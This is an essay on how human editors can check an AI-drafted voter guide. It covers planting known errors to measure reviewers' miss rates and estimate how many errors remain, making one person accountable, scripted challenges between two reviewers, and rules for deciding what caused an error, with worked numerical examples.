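Airports test baggage screeners with fake threats. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way to measure how well screeners detect threats. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would have little to measure without it.

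Planted threats may also help screeners catch real ones, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Rarity seems to make people less willing to report a threat, so adding fake ones should make them more willing, though screeners may also raise more false alarms. Feedback on the planted threats may help too, since screeners would otherwise almost never learn that they had missed something.

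To use this method on a voter guide, a coordinator would collect errors that Claude has made before and put similar ones into some extra entries. The editors would know that the guide contains planted errors, but not where. After the review, the coordinator would count the planted errors that the editors missed and remove the extra entries.

An editor who catches every planted error may still miss others. Someone who misses a share $m$ of errors has a probability of $(1-m)^n$ of catching all $n$ planted ones. With 30 planted errors, this probability falls to 5% when $m$ is about 9.5%, so catching all 30 puts the editor's miss rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the coordinator would need to plant about 300 errors.

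The miss rate also makes it possible to estimate how many real errors remain. If an editor finds $F$ real errors and misses a share $m$ of them, the number remaining is about

$$R = \frac{F\,m}{1-m}$$

Suppose Claude's draft contains 1,000 budget figures and 100 summaries of candidates' positions:

| | Budget figures | Candidate summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,000 | 100 |
| Error rate | 2% | 40% |
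| Share of errors missed | 20% | 50% |
| Errors found | 16 | 20 |
| Errors remaining | 4 | 20 |

The summaries have a tenth as many entries as the budget figures, but five times as many errors remain in them after review. A single test of the whole guide could hide this. If the coordinator planted errors in proportion to the number of entries, ten of every eleven would be in the budget figures, and the overall miss rate would appear to be 23%. Since the editor found 36 errors, the team would estimate that 11 remained, when the real number is 24. Each domain therefore needs a separate test with its own planted errors.

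These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An editor who catches an impossible deadline such as 31 June may still miss subtler errors. Basing the planted errors on Claude's past mistakes should help, but only the mistakes that someone caught are available to use, so the hardest ones to spot may be missing. A planted error could also end up in print if the coordinator forgets to remove it.

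Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command used the same method on people supervising an AI agent, but each tester saw only one planted error. It didn't test whether seeing planted errors regularly, with feedback, would have made them more careful.

### Making someone answerable for the check

People who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to look more carefully. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

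Professional pilots were harder to influence. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in a flight simulator, telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the result doesn't show that a manager could get the same behaviour by demanding it.

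Experiments on generative AI have the same weakness. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. In one, people reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop, two of which contained mistakes, such as a claim that the shop never closed. Some participants had to justify their decisions to a manager. People who felt more accountable reported less complacency, and people who reported less complacency accepted fewer of the faulty posts, but Le and Kunz found no direct effect of accountability on acceptance. Their analysis also used how accountable people said they felt rather than which instructions they had received, so conscientious people may have both felt more accountable and checked more.

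What people are accountable for may also matter. In another of the experiments, complacent participants were more inclined to trust wrong output if the company judged them by whether they followed its procedures, but not if it judged them by results. An editor whose manager checks only that every box is ticked can tick the boxes without looking. However, a manager can't judge results in a domain where errors rarely come to light. Planted errors partly solve this, because the manager can count how many each editor caught.

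The responsibility should probably belong to one named person. Le and Kunz found that complacent people were less willing to check an AI's work when they shared a task with a team, but not when they worked alone. Accountability also takes time. In an experiment by León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to explain their strategy took longer. A manager who punishes every missed error may discourage people from reporting the ones they missed.

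### Giving a second person something to challenge

Adding a second reviewer doesn't automatically catch more errors. Airline crews divide the work so that one pilot flies while the other monitors and must speak up when something departs from the plan, which looks like a good model for reviewing AI output. In Skitka's experiment, however, pairs did no better than people working alone. The pairs overlooked an average of 1.85 of the six problems that the automated aid failed to mention, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss only about 10%.

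The experiment may underestimate what a trained crew can do, because the participants were students and the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring. But Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a companion study of professional pilot crews. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that the bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

Two people looking at the same screen may miss an error for the same reason, or each may assume the other is watching. A challenge procedure is meant to prevent this by giving the second person a specific job. For example, when one editor says "The deadline is 5 October", a colleague must ask "Which page says so, and for which method of registration?" The first editor must then open the page and read out the answer. If a second page might repeat the first page's mistake, the colleague checks a different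 source.

This is a proposal for AI review, and Skitka's results concern crews without such a script. The procedure roughly doubles staff time, so it makes most sense for a small number of outputs that could do serious harm. The team can plant errors to check whether the challenge is working. If pairs miss as many as individuals do, the second reviewer isn't helping.

### Deciding causes by rules written in advance

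After reviewers find an error, they have to decide what caused it, and a high opinion of the model can influence that decision. Four proposed rules could make it harder to excuse errors selectively. The rules follow from research on how people explain failures, but they have not been tested directly on AI output.

The team should write down what counts as an error before anyone sees the output. In a summary of a candidate's positions, an error might be any position that the candidate's own words do not support. Without a written definition, an editor who admires the writing could decide afterwards that a misstatement was a fair interpretation. The definition won't cover everything, so the log should also have a place for anything else that looks odd.

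Reviewers should log every anomaly, including those they think are harmless or their own fault. If they log only the ones that seem important, they are already choosing which errors to excuse. Each entry should contain the exact request, the output, the model's version and any record of its searches, with a separate column for the suspected cause. If nobody can establish the cause, the error should stay in the log as unexplained.

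Before calling an error a slip, the reviewer should rerun the task a fixed number of times in new conversations. The number should be fixed because a reviewer who keeps going until the first correct answer will eventually get one from almost any model. A model that fails half the time has about a 3% chance of getting five right in a row. For a long agent task, five reruns may be too expensive, and the team may have to leave the cause undetermined.

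A second reviewer should judge the cause of each error without seeing the first reviewer's explanation or the model's name. The coordinator could include some errors by freelance writers to see whether the team is more lenient towards the model. If the two reviewers disagree, they should name a test that would settle it, such as giving the model the correct web page. They may still share an assumption, especially if both use the same model every day.

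### A worked protocol for three domains

Suppose three editors and a coordinator are reviewing a voter guide that Claude drafted. The guide contains 1,000 budget figures, 100 registration deadlines and 100 summaries of candidates' positions. Nobody has tested these procedures together, but the team could combine them as follows.

1. The coordinator defines an error in each domain. A figure is wrong if it differs from the published budget, a deadline if it differs from the state's election page, and a summary if the candidate's own words do not support it.
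2. Each editor takes responsibility for one domain and practises on some of Claude's earlier errors there.
3. The coordinator adds 30 extra entries with planted errors to each domain.
4. The budget editor runs a program that compares the figures with the published budget. The deadlines editor looks up each date before reading Claude's. The summaries editor sees the statements that Claude used as sources, but not its reasoning or confidence.
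5. The editors log every anomaly. The coordinator then removes the planted entries and estimates how many real errors remain in each domain.

The review might produce these results:

| Domain | Real errors found | Planted errors caught | Estimated errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget figures | 20 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Deadlines | 27 | 27 of 30 | 3 |
| Summaries | 20 | 15 of 30 | 20 |

The team can correct the 20 budget figures and publish them, because the program probably missed no more than two errors, even allowing for luck in the test. Three wrong deadlines could keep people from voting, so a different editor looks up all 100 deadlines again, with new planted errors among them.

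The summaries are not fit to publish. An estimated 20 errors remain, though the test results are compatible with anything from about 9 to 44. Another reviewer who also missed half the errors would leave about ten. The team therefore replaces the summaries with quotations from the candidates, which are easier to check.

The deadlines editor thinks old web pages caused 12 of the 27 wrong dates. A colleague gives Claude the current page for each of the 12 and asks for the date five times, each time in a new conversation. Claude gets eight of them right every time, so its search tool probably caused those errors. The other four had some other cause. But voters would have seen all 27 wrong dates if nobody had checked, so the team records an error rate of about 30% for Claude with its usual search tool, including the three errors that probably remained.

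The editors need six hours to review the planted entries, at two minutes per deadline and ten per summary. The team could save time on the next guide by planting fewer errors in the budget figures, if the program and the budget format stay the same. It should keep looking up every deadline until an engineer has repaired the search tool and a new random sample shows that the error rate has fallen. If the team changes to a different model, it can reuse the definitions and many of the planted errors, but it should restart each domain's record from zero.
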